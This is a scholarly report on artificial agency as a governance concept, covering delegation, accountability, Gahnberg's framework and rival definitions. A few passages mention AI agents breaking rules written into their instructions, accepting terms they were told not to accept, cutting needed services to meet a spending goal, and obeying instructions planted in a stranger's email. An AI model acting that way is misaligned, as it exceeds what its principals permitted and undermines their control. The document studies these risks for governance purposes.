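# Artificial agency as a governance concept: delegating decisions without equivalent accountability

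## Delegation, authority and accountability among people

Artificial agency is the capacity of software systems and robots to make decisions and shape what people do. These systems, called artificial agents, take in information from their environment and act on that environment. Artificial agency became a topic in governance because organisations now let artificial agents make choices that staff used to make, such as whom to interview or whose tax return to check. Staff can explain such choices to a manager or a court, and can lose their jobs over them. People disagree about whether artificial agents can be held accountable in any comparable way. Carl Gahnberg's 2021 paper in the journal *Policy and Society* is the fullest statement of artificial agency as a governance concept. Scholars disagree about what, if anything, is new about the concept.

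All of those views rely on a comparison with human delegates. Delegation among people is messier than the comparison usually makes it seem, so this report discusses it first.

### Handing over a decision

To delegate is to give someone a task together with the authority to make the decisions it requires. The principal gives this authority, and the delegate receives it. (Political scientists usually call the delegate the "agent", which is confusing when the subject includes software agents.) Principals delegate because they lack the attention, expertise or information to do everything themselves (Mateescu, 2026, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*). They gain a specialist's competence but give up some direct control.

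A benefits minister, for example, has the legal power to decide claims but cannot read millions of them, so the department authorises caseworkers to decide claims for a particular benefit, under set rules and on specified kinds of evidence. Within those limits, a caseworker has decision authority, meaning that the caseworker's decision takes effect without anyone deciding the claim again.

The caseworker then has to use discretion, because no rulebook settles every case. They may have to judge whether an applicant is fit for work, or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay. According to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the Dutch officials who once awarded student grants had enormous room for judgement. On occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an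 education. Officials also gave a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes.

Such discretion is power, so the delegate is accountable to the principal for using it. In the Dutch grants office, a superior had to approve decisions, and in municipal social services, legal staff used to check decisions before they went out. The principal also remains accountable to outsiders. A claimant who loses can object and then go to court, and parliament can question the minister. Neither has to find out first which caseworker handled the file. In Mateescu's account, delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it.

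### What accountability requires

Most of this literature starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a meaning narrow enough for researchers to check whether it applied.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its own conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

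Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible sanctions is merely supplying information, though no sanction has to be imposed. He writes "consequences" where others write "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without any formal power to punish, and because publicity can serve as a penalty. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public reputation and her career through publicity.

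The forum need not be the principal. A court that hears a benefits appeal, for example, never delegated anything to the department. In politics the two are usually the same. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs back up the same chain, so representatives and ministers are each a forum for those below them and an actor accountable to those above.

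Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which both resemble it. An office that publishes its data is transparent, but publishing doesn't make it answer to anyone in particular. Control covers every way of directing conduct, including orders, budgets and incentives, most of which involve no explaining. Much of what engineers do to an AI system, from writing its instructions to retraining it, is control in this sense.

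Later writers have mostly refined the scheme. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards the forum uses to judge, and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, split answerability into the actor's capacity and willingness to reveal reasons and the other side's right to ask for them. The split is useful for machines because software could supply reasons that nobody has a right to demand, or fail to supply usable ones to someone who has that right.

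### Moral responsibility and liability

Accountability, responsibility and liability are different ideas, although people often use the words as synonyms. Bovens notes that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not distinguish it from "responsibility".

Moral responsibility is about who deserves praise or blame. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Someone can be to blame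 for a wrong even if no forum ever examines it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without personal fault. Philosophers have argued over whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Thompson points out that a court can fine an organisation even if it is not a moral agent, and that compensation and deterrence work no less well in that case.

Accountability is also distinct from blame. A minister who had no way of knowing about a caseworker's error may still have to explain it to parliament, and even resign over it. That minister is accountable but quite possibly blameless. Conversely, people who may be to blame are sometimes not held accountable. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 produced a very detailed account but deliberately declined to assign individual blame. Critics objected that it had held no individual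 accountable, and Thompson largely agrees with them.

When someone complains that "no one is responsible" for what an AI system did, it helps to ask which of the three is missing. A company may owe compensation for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

### The problem of many hands

Even when every decision-maker is human, a forum can struggle to identify whom to hold to account. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible, and he named this the problem of many hands. According to Bovens, an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" because drafts cross several desks, committee members leave before their ideas take effect, and newcomers follow rules whose origin nobody remembers.

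Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. It can hold every member responsible for the conduct of the whole organisation, which is quick but usually unfair, except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, though it also requires the most investigation.

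Thompson thinks forums give up too early on working out who is responsible. Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because the same reasoning would clear every official in turn, leaving nobody to blame. But Thompson concedes that even after a forum has apportioned blame as far as it can, the harm may still be far larger than the sum of everyone's faults.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a responsibility void, no one involved is responsible for the outcome. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, so a forum still has people to question.

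### One claim, decided twice

Suppose a woman with a back injury claims a sickness benefit. A caseworker assesses her claim, concludes that she could do desk work, and refuses it. In Britain she is entitled to a written explanation of any benefits decision she can appeal, as *Good decision making* (2025), an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, notes. A tribunal can overturn the refusal. The caseworker's supervisor can also ask about it, and may reprimand the caseworker if he or she never opened the doctor's letter.

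Now the department gives the same file to an AI agent, and the agent's refusal takes effect without anyone reviewing it. British law has long allowed something similar. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a benefits decision. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a similar Australian provision. In the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

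The Dutch computer calculated by fixed rules. AI agents work from vague instructions, so their users delegate considerable authority over how to do the task as well as the task itself, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes. Judging whether someone with a bad back can do desk work requires that latitude. Some agencies say they do not grant it to AI. In Missouri, only caseworkers decide eligibility, AI Magazine (2026) reported, and Michigan uses its AI tool to help employees check cases before payment, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Despite section 2, Britain's benefits department maintained that its automation replaced only processing steps and never the decision, as JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) recorded. The second half of the example is therefore hypothetical, though not far-fetched.

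Here is what happens to each of Bovens's elements.

| Element | Caseworker decides | AI agent decides | Fate of the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Caseworker and supervisor; department and tribunal | Officer in charge of the system and that officer's superiors; department and tribunal | Survives outside the department; moves to another person inside it |
| Obligation | Caseworker and department both owe an account | Officer and department owe one; the software owes nothing | Moves from caseworker to officer |
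| Explanation | Caseworker gives the reasons | Department gives reasons that the software may have drafted | Survives in form |
| The actor's own conduct | Caseworker explains a choice the caseworker made | Officer explains how the department set up and supervised the system | Vanishes for the choice itself |
| Questions | Supervisor and tribunal can ask why | Both can still ask, but no person knows at first hand | Survives, with weaker answers |
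| Judgement | Tribunal judges the refusal; supervisor judges the caseworker | Tribunal judges the refusal; superiors judge the officer | Survives for the refusal; moves for the person |
| Consequences | Reversal for the department; a reprimand for the caseworker | Reversal for the department; perhaps a reprimand for the officer | Survives for the department; vanishes for whatever made the choice |

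The claimant's standing before the tribunal hardly changes. Most of the damage is inside the department, and the fourth row shows the worst of it. The officer can explain why the department bought the system and how often staff check its results, but when asked why this claim failed, can only read out what the software produced.

Loi and Spielkamp give a good example of how hollow accountability can be. A poorly trained employee in a public personnel office, short of time and under pressure from management, ranks job candidates with software unsuited to the post. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully says that the rating looked like the best available guide. No reasonable person should be satisfied with that answer. Yet the rejected candidate may have no right to question her boss or the software's developer, who did at least as much to cause the result.

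Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. The claim about questioning seems too strong for an agent built on a language model, which will answer any number of questions from a tribunal. But it is hard to know whether its answers describe what actually produced the refusal. Caseworkers also rationalise their decisions, but a caseworker who invents a reason takes a personal risk that the software does not face.

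Delegating to an AI agent can also remove the incentive that comes from expecting to be questioned, a loss the table does not show. Bovens remarks that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their behaviour beforehand. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) makes a related point about artificial agents, which may need to choose their actions, and the records they keep, knowing they may be asked to account for them. A caseworker who expects a question about the doctor's letter has a reason to read it, but an AI agent has no such reason unless someone builds in a substitute.

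Less of this is new than one might think. By the early 1980s the Dutch officials in charge of student grants still formally assessed each application, but Bovens and Zouridis found that in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. Discretion had moved to the designers who turned legislation into code, and Bovens and Zouridis already asked to whom those designers were accountable. Zouridis and colleagues later examined the child benefit and income tax systems and found the decision rules so deeply embedded in them that even IT experts could not isolate the rules. Formally, authority still ran through ministers and top managers, as before. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that the accountability problems they describe are not necessarily distinctive to AI.

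Still, people had written the Dutch rules, even if nobody could find them afterwards. An AI agent that weighs the doctor's letter itself may apply a standard that no one wrote down. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a shift from a predictable tool to an autonomous actor whose behaviour people may no longer fully control.

Researchers disagree about what people transfer when they delegate to a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, whether the recipient is a person or an AI system. In the benefits office, the machine clearly receives authority, but it is hard to see that it also receives accountability. It is an open question whether the power to decide passes to the machine while the duty to answer for decisions stays with people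 or is lost. If it does, a further question is whether this problem is new or the same one ministers have had since they first relied on other people to read files for them.

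## Gahnberg's account of artificial agency as the thing to be governed

*What rules?* (Gahnberg, 2021) aims to describe the power to decide, which the machine received in the benefits office, and to show how rules can govern it. Gahnberg was then a doctoral student in international relations in Geneva. He had also advised the Internet Society on policy since 2015, according to his profile at GigaNet, a network of scholars of internet governance. That background may explain why the paper gives technical standards and websites' terms of service at least as much space as laws.

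### Why agency and not intelligence

Gahnberg thinks intelligence is a poor starting point for governing AI. No definition of AI is generally accepted, and the common one, making machines intelligent, keeps shifting as people get used to each advance. He calls intelligence a "nebulous success metric", meaning a measure of how well a system performs. A regulator can't learn from it what the system decides or whom the decisions affect.

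Agency depends on where people deploy a system. A crude scoring program that prices insurance for millions of people may need more governance than an excellent chess program. An account based on agency also remains usable as the technology improves. Gahnberg wants his framework to cover everything from poker bots to autonomous weapons, including older software that nobody called AI.

Gahnberg gives up the ability to distinguish between agents by how capable they are. His framework describes two agents with the same task, tools and information identically, even if one is far better at the task and may find harmful shortcuts that the other would miss.

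### An agent from a textbook, agency from social theory

Gahnberg takes the definition of an artificial agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A self-driving car perceives through cameras and acts through brakes, for example, while a piece of software uses inputs and outputs. A rational agent does the right thing according to some performance measure. Learning helps because the agent can then rely on what it perceives as well as on its initial settings.

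This engineering definition includes thermostats, but it doesn't explain why anyone should govern such a thing. To explain that, Gahnberg turns to material agency, a technology's capacity to act without human intervention. Human agency, by contrast, is people's capacity to form and realise goals. Attributing material agency to a technology does not imply that it has a mind or goals of its own.

The idea comes from social theorists who objected to explaining society by people alone. Gahnberg cites the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated objects as actors in social life, and the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the design of a technology can establish power and authority. Winner called such technologies "forms of order". A speed bump, for example, slows drivers even when no police officer is watching, so any explanation of why traffic on that street is slow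 has to mention it.

Gahnberg makes the same point in social science terms. An intervening variable only passes on the effect of an earlier cause, as a letter passes on an official's decision. He argues that artificial agents often do more than this and help explain outcomes in their own right. If an insurer's software produces premiums that no underwriter would have set, the insurer's wish to make money doesn't fully explain them.

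Attributing material agency to software is therefore a claim about causes, not blame. Someone can accept that the software helps to explain the premium and still hold the insurer fully responsible for it.

### The definition, part by part

Gahnberg distinguishes artificial agents from objects such as speed bumps, which also have material agency. His definition of artificial agency has three parts: people can hand decisions over to the agent, the agent can change what people take the world to consist of (he writes that it can "re-ontologize" the world), and it can regulate behaviour. He adds that it does these things in ways that are hard to predict and hard to see into.

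His main example of delegated decision-making is insurance pricing. An algorithm may set a premium by weighing hundreds or thousands of facts about a customer. Because it can consider far more than an underwriter could, it decides by a different logic, even though it appears to do the same job. Machine learning extends the delegation because the system infers its decision rules from data. The people in charge therefore delegate writing the rules as well as applying them, a point Gahnberg takes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In the Dutch grants office, by contrast, programmers wrote the rules.

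An ontology is an account of what exists and what kinds of things there are. Software "re-ontologizes" the world when it sorts things in a new way and people start acting on the sorting. Search engines do this by ranking sites, so a site on the fortieth page of results effectively doesn't exist for most users. Predictive policing software classifies parts of a city as more or less dangerous, which can change how officers see and treat whole groups of people. Some predictions alter the thing they predict, as when a forecast of a share price prompts trades that move the price.

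Gahnberg also worries about what comes to count as knowledge. These systems work from correlations, and organisations increasingly treat a correlation in a large dataset as enough reason to act without asking what causes it.

Regulating behaviour means steering what people do. Other scholars call this algorithmic governance, and the overview article *Algorithmic governance* examines it in the public sector, the management of workers and online communication. A search engine regulates behaviour because people mostly visit the sites it shows them. Self-driving cars regulate behaviour more directly. The law often lets a human driver choose in an emergency and justify the choice later. A self-driving car's developers may have to make the same choice in code beforehand, and the car then applies it every time.

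The second and third parts of the definition, describing the world and directing conduct within it, overlap because ranking and risk maps do both. A map that marks a street as dangerous describes the street, and it also regulates behaviour once a police force uses it to plan patrols.

Gahnberg illustrates unpredictability with the image classifier in Google Photos, which labelled some Black people as "gorillas" even though nobody had written a rule to that effect. Google found the fault so hard to fix that it reportedly removed the category.

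Opacity has several sources, which call for different remedies. Companies keep their code secret, and some code is too long or technical for most people to follow. Neural networks can be hard to understand even for those who built them. A court can order a company to disclose its code, but disclosure won't help much if the company's own engineers can't interpret the model.

Read strictly, Gahnberg's definition of artificial agency requires a system to be both unpredictable and opaque. The Dutch child benefit system, which is separate from the one for student grants, meets only the second condition. According to Zouridis and colleagues, even IT experts couldn't isolate its decision rules, but the rules were fixed, so its decisions were predictable in principle. On this reading, the system has no artificial agency, although it made most of the decisions. Yet Gahnberg's framework for rules applies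 to every artificial agent, however simple. He doesn't explain how unpredictable a system must be before it counts, or to whom it must be opaque.

### Four properties that rules can reach

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig advise designers to begin by specifying an agent's performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. Gahnberg uses this list to identify where rules can apply, but replaces actuators and sensors with actions and percepts, the latter being the information that reaches the agent.

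Gahnberg uses "rules" broadly to include laws, norms, technical standards and terms of service. A private body can make rules as long as the people they govern recognise them as legitimate. On his account, AI governance consists of the shared rules that "define, constrain and shape expectations about" the four properties. Some rules restrict an agent, while others help its designers solve a problem.

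| Property | What it settles | Rules that restrict it | Rules and services that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | What counts as success | A proposed norm against fully autonomous lethal weapons; duties to give reasons for refusing credit | A draft engineering standard for measuring transparency |
| Environment | Where the agent operates | Permits for test roads; a poker site's ban on bots | Training data that better reflect the population |
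| Actions | What the agent may do | Twitter's ban on automated "likes" | A draft engineering standard for failing safely |
| Percepts | What information reaches the agent | Privacy law; a browser signal that asks sites not to track the user | Privacy statements that software can read |

Self-driving cars show that the properties can vary independently. Two cars may drive in the same city with the same cameras and controls, but one optimises for safety and the other for speed. Or both may optimise for safety, but one needs a human to work the accelerator. Volvo's trial in Gothenburg restricted only the environment, by keeping its cars to 50 kilometres of road in and around the city.

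The rules also differ in how specifically they constrain the software. The norm against autonomous weapons rules out an entire purpose. The German ethics commission on automated driving made a much more detailed recommendation, that cars facing an unavoidable crash should not distinguish between victims by features such as age or gender. Programmers would have to follow that rule line by line as they write the code.

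Private rule-makers matter throughout Gahnberg's account. The Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, devised the six levels of driving automation, which run from fully manual to fully automated and classify vehicles by the actions they have taken over from the driver. The US Department of Transportation then adopted the levels and made manufacturers responsible for determining each vehicle's level. A regulator who looked only at statutes would have missed that the categories came from a private body.

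Some of Gahnberg's sorting is debatable. He puts training data under "environment" because an agent learns about the world from them. His example is the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded after face-recognition software trained mostly on white faces failed to recognise hers. But training data affect what an agent learns before it starts work, and a rule about them is quite unlike a rule about which roads a car may use.

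### An agent with a company's passwords

The paper predates AI agents that use ordinary business accounts, so these agents are a fair test of whether the framework is as general as Gahnberg claims. For example, a company might give an AI agent the logins to its email and purchasing accounts and tell it to cut spending on software subscriptions.

The company sets the performance measure, which is lower spending. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The agent may decide to cancel a program that the legal department opens once a year, and it will have followed the instruction. A better rule would change the measure, for instance to lowering spending without interrupting anyone's work.

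The environment includes the two accounts, the suppliers' websites and everyone who receives the agent's emails. Suppliers may ban automated customers in their terms of service, much as the poker site did. The agent's percepts include years of staff correspondence, some of it personal, so privacy law applies. They may also include a stranger's email containing instructions that the agent mistakes for the company's.

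Suppose a company's agent can send messages, cancel contracts and accept new terms. The company might cap its spending or require a manager's approval for each cancellation. Gahnberg's category is too coarse for this case. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates what an agent's design makes possible, what it has permission to do and what it actually does. An employee, for example, may have full administrator access but, by policy, use it for only a few everyday tasks. According to the article, nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep a capable agent below what its design allows. If the company writes "do not accept new terms" into the agent's instructions, the agent loses permission to accept them but is still able to.

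Passwords also make it harder to restrict an agent's properties separately. In a car, the camera and the brakes are separate parts, and an engineer can restrict one without touching the other. An email login lets the agent both read and send messages, and it brings every correspondent into the agent's environment, so one credential changes three of the four properties at once. The framework is still useful, but mainly as a reason to split up the credential, for example by letting the agent read the inbox but not send from it.

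Gahnberg anticipated agents made of other agents. A self-driving car contains an image classifier that tells pedestrians from plastic bags, and if the classifier is wrong, the driving system will act on the mistake. He concludes that rules may have to cover the classifier as well as the car. But a car's designers decide in advance what each component does. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes newer systems in which one agent receives a goal, splits it into tasks, hands these to specialised agents and may then delegate them again. The decision becomes a network of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and reasoning. One could still list four properties for every agent, but if the system divides up the work as it goes, the list would be complete only after the work was done.

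### Whether the rules bind anyone

Gahnberg describes rules but does not test whether anybody obeys them. He calls his examples "aspirational governance mechanisms" and says that finding out whether they really govern would take a closer and more systematic study. For example, a website may ban automated likes, but enforcing the ban might take a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

This gap is bigger than the modest wording suggests, because Gahnberg defines governance by rules that people recognise. Two of his examples of rules about percepts look weak by that standard. He notes that few sites had adopted the do-not-track signal and that the main specification for machine-readable privacy statements was already obsolete.

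Whether agents themselves follow rules is also a question that hardly came up in 2021. Gahnberg's rules are addressed to the people who design and deploy agents, but an agent built on a language model can receive a rule directly, in words, and then break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines how framing, context and social signals affect whether such agents comply. It argues that if compliance varies with the pressures in a particular workplace, a single benchmark test before deployment won't be enough, and choosing a model becomes a governance decision as well as one about cost and performance. A study of Gahnberg's rules would now have to check both whether companies adopt them and whether the agents then follow them.

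### Accountability is a further claim

Gahnberg writes very little about accountability. He lists it among the concerns of earlier scholars, and near the end he suggests that his framework could help identify AI's "governors", meaning whoever makes the rules that shape it. These may include programmers on Stack Overflow, a website where developers share solutions that others reuse. He writes that knowing who the governors are could inform "the need for new accountability mechanisms", but he doesn't propose any.

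Most of Gahnberg's rules are control in Bovens's sense, not accountability. The closest to an exception is American credit law, which entitles customers to the reasons when a lender turns them down, even if an automated score led to the refusal. Those reasons give the customer something to dispute. But Gahnberg cites the law as a limit on which performance measures a lender may use, and doesn't discuss what the customer can do with the reasons.

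So the idea that organisations delegate decisions "without equivalent accountability" needs an argument that Gahnberg doesn't make. Taeihagh (2021) provides part of one in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, the introduction to the special issue of *Policy and Society* that contained Gahnberg's paper. He argues that the law has treated machines as tools under a human operator's control, but that systems that adapt their own rules weaken that control, so people cannot always be expected to bear responsibility for what the systems do. One could accept Gahnberg's definition and still reject this argument, for instance by holding that a company is responsible for whatever it chooses to deploy.

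### A thin reception

Taeihagh's introduction also contains an early summary of Gahnberg's paper that shifts its emphasis. Taeihagh identifies "being delegated authority" to perform tasks as the common feature of AI applications. Gahnberg wrote of delegated decision-making, which is weaker because software can make decisions that nobody has formally authorised it to make. Taeihagh also presents the paper as a case for new regulatory strategies, though Gahnberg holds that the study of governance should describe rules rather than prescribe them.

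The other contributors to the issue mostly worked on different problems. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, analysed how 49 policy documents framed the governance of AI. Others compared national strategies, studied care robots or examined liability for car crashes. Taeihagh's summaries of these six articles don't mention artificial agency.

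Later work has made little use of Gahnberg's paper. It has two citations in RePEc, an economics index that undercounts because it covers only part of the literature. Stronger evidence comes from Janssen's *Responsible governance of generative AI* (2025), published in the same journal, which discusses systems of many interacting agents and cites Taeihagh's introduction and another article from the special issue, but not Gahnberg.

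Newer work on AI agents often starts from law instead of social theory. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews Noam Kolt's legal analysis of AI agents and Anat Lior's comparison with the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Kolt is concerned with the familiar problems of principals, whose agents know more than they do, have discretion and may serve someone else. Gahnberg's paper doesn't discuss loyalty, because material agency implies nothing about whose interests a technology serves.

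Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also propose a four-part framework, but its parts are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each of which comes in degrees. Their framework would distinguish between the two agents that Gahnberg's describes identically. Gahnberg's is still better at showing a rule-maker what a rule could change, because it is easier to forbid an agent to read an inbox than to order it to be less general.

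Bryson (2026) also used the phrase "artificial agency", for a keynote on ethics and regulation titled *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, and philosophers dispute what agency should mean in governance, as in *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*. Governments have largely kept the mental vocabulary that Gahnberg hoped to avoid. *Mind The Gap* (2026) found official definitions from the European Commission, New South Wales, Singapore and elsewhere that credit AI with reasoning, judgement or planning, and argues that such language makes regulators imagine a deliberating agent that does not exist. But the same criticism applies to "decision-making" and "learning", and Gahnberg relies on both terms.

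## Rival definitions of artificial agency and what each lets a regulator see

Philosophers and computer scientists have defined artificial agency in many other ways, but few of them did so in order to write rules. Some wanted to know whether software can do wrong, and others whether it might one day deserve moral consideration. A definition that works well for such a purpose can produce strange results when a regulator uses it.

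Three systems help show how the definitions differ. The first is a wall thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C. The second is a credit-scoring model that a bank trained on past loans and no longer updates. It gives each applicant a score, which the loan officer nearly always follows. The third, an AI agent built on a language model, checks a company's invoices every morning, keeps notes on suppliers, and can pay up to £5,000 without approval. Most people would want rules for the credit model and the payment agent but not for the thermostat, yet few definitions of agency draw the line there.

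### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) give an influential definition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They wanted to discuss the good and evil that software does without first settling whether software has a mind. On their account, an agent can change its state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). A thermostat is interactive because it switches when the room gets cold, but it isn't an agent because it never switches unprompted and can't rewrite its own rule.

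Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to describe. An applicant who sees a single score is dealing with a fixed formula that runs only when it receives an application. An auditor who follows the bank's lending system for five years may see the model retrained every January, so that the rules change even when no application has arrived. The model alone isn't an agent, but the larger system might be. This is a problem for regulators because a bank could choose whichever description keeps its model out of scope.

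Floridi and Sanders also treat morality as a threshold on an agent's observable behaviour. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The payment agent's threshold might be never to pay an unverified account. A single violation would make the agent evil but not responsible, because Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. This separation is useful because it lets an auditor condemn a payment before working out who should answer for it, but the auditor could do that just as well without calling the software a moral agent.

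*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to this work, asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. The three criteria can't answer that because they describe how software behaves, and a designer's responsibility also depends on what the designer knew and chose to release.

Floridi later put the idea more bluntly in the title of Floridi (2023), *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. Moritz College of Law's lecture announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, summarises his position that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning, so successful action no longer requires intelligence. Floridi therefore suggests asking what kind of agent AI is instead of debating whether it really thinks. Gahnberg had a similar reason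 for preferring agency to intelligence. Floridi's advice is good, but it doesn't help much in deciding which systems count as agents, since a thermostat also acts effectively without understanding anything. A talk, PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, recommended defining AI in a way that leaves open whether it is an agent.

### Profiles in place of a yes or no

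Many later writers think that classifying systems simply as agents or non-agents loses most of the useful information. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) instead profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (direct impact on the world), long-term planning and acting for reasons.

A system must be goal-directed to count as an agent. It is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations, so that ascribing a goal to it helps people predict what it will do. A chess engine qualifies because an opponent can often predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen, while a pocket calculator doesn't because it keeps seeking no particular state. At a higher level, a system evaluates possible actions by their likely outcomes instead of repeating whatever worked before.

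The other dimensions describe how a system pursues its goals. Dung counts a system as autonomous if it can start acting without a prompt, and as more autonomous if it relies more on learning than on what its designers built in. A system has no efficacy if it only informs a person who then acts, some if it acts under supervision, and a lot if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring. It can plan if it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension, but on this account a system can do it without consciousness if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

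The thermostat is hard to classify. It keeps a room at 20°C even after someone opens a window, which sounds like maintaining a state. But Wong (2025) explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* that people can understand a thermostat by knowing what it is designed for, without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

Dung also says that one system has more agency than another overall when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. A warehouse robot might work unsupervised but barely plan, while a chatbot might write excellent ten-year plans but have no way to carry them out. A regulator who wants a single threshold above which companies need a licence would have to decide how to weigh planning against efficacy. Dung is interested in comparing minds, which doesn't require such a weighting, and so doesn't provide one.

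Researchers concerned with policy had already drawn up a shorter list. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that increase it:

- underspecification, meaning that people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world without a person in between
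- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, meaning that it makes decisions that depend on one another over time

Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, but its user no longer decides which papers matter. Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, and to anticipate harms before the public widely used such systems. Companies now deploy them routinely, so the list now describes existing systems.

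In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science, then designed their four-part profile (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) explicitly for governance. For autonomy, they adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, starting with a system that can act only as its principal dictates. They profiled four real systems, including a Waymo car and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They argue that an agent that follows a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous testing and monitoring. A regulator who applies one standard to both will be too strict with the first or too lax with the second.

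The most recent profile, in Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), has seven dimensions. It adds capacities such as forming expectations and learning when they turn out wrong. Chai and Railton regard a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust as a low-level agent. They note that people don't usually regard systems that only predict or categorise as agents, which would exclude the credit model.

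Nearly every list of an agent's properties includes "autonomy", but the word's meaning varies. For Floridi and Sanders, it means changing state without a stimulus. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it means acting without external direction or control. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own learning, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found that many governance scholars have relied on this definition. A payment agent that starts itself at six, follows a fixed procedure and works under a manager's supervision is autonomous only in Floridi and Sanders's sense. A statute that used "autonomous" without defining it would therefore invite litigation over its meaning.

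### Agency as impact

All of these writers define agency by what a system can do. Soltanzadeh, who writes on the philosophy of technology, thinks this is a mistake that has affected policy. Many proposals for human oversight assume that people are rational and understand context, and that putting a person beside a machine therefore makes its decisions acceptable.

Soltanzadeh objects that some of the capacities in question don't belong to any one party. When a radar operator identifies a missile, the judgement comes from the operator and the radar together, and nobody can trace it to either alone. Working with machines can also weaken human capacities, because people lose skills or defer to the software. And an employer can't get an operator's judgement without the operator's capacity to be tired, frightened or distracted. Smarter AI wouldn't solve these problems, because they arise from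 how people and machines work together.

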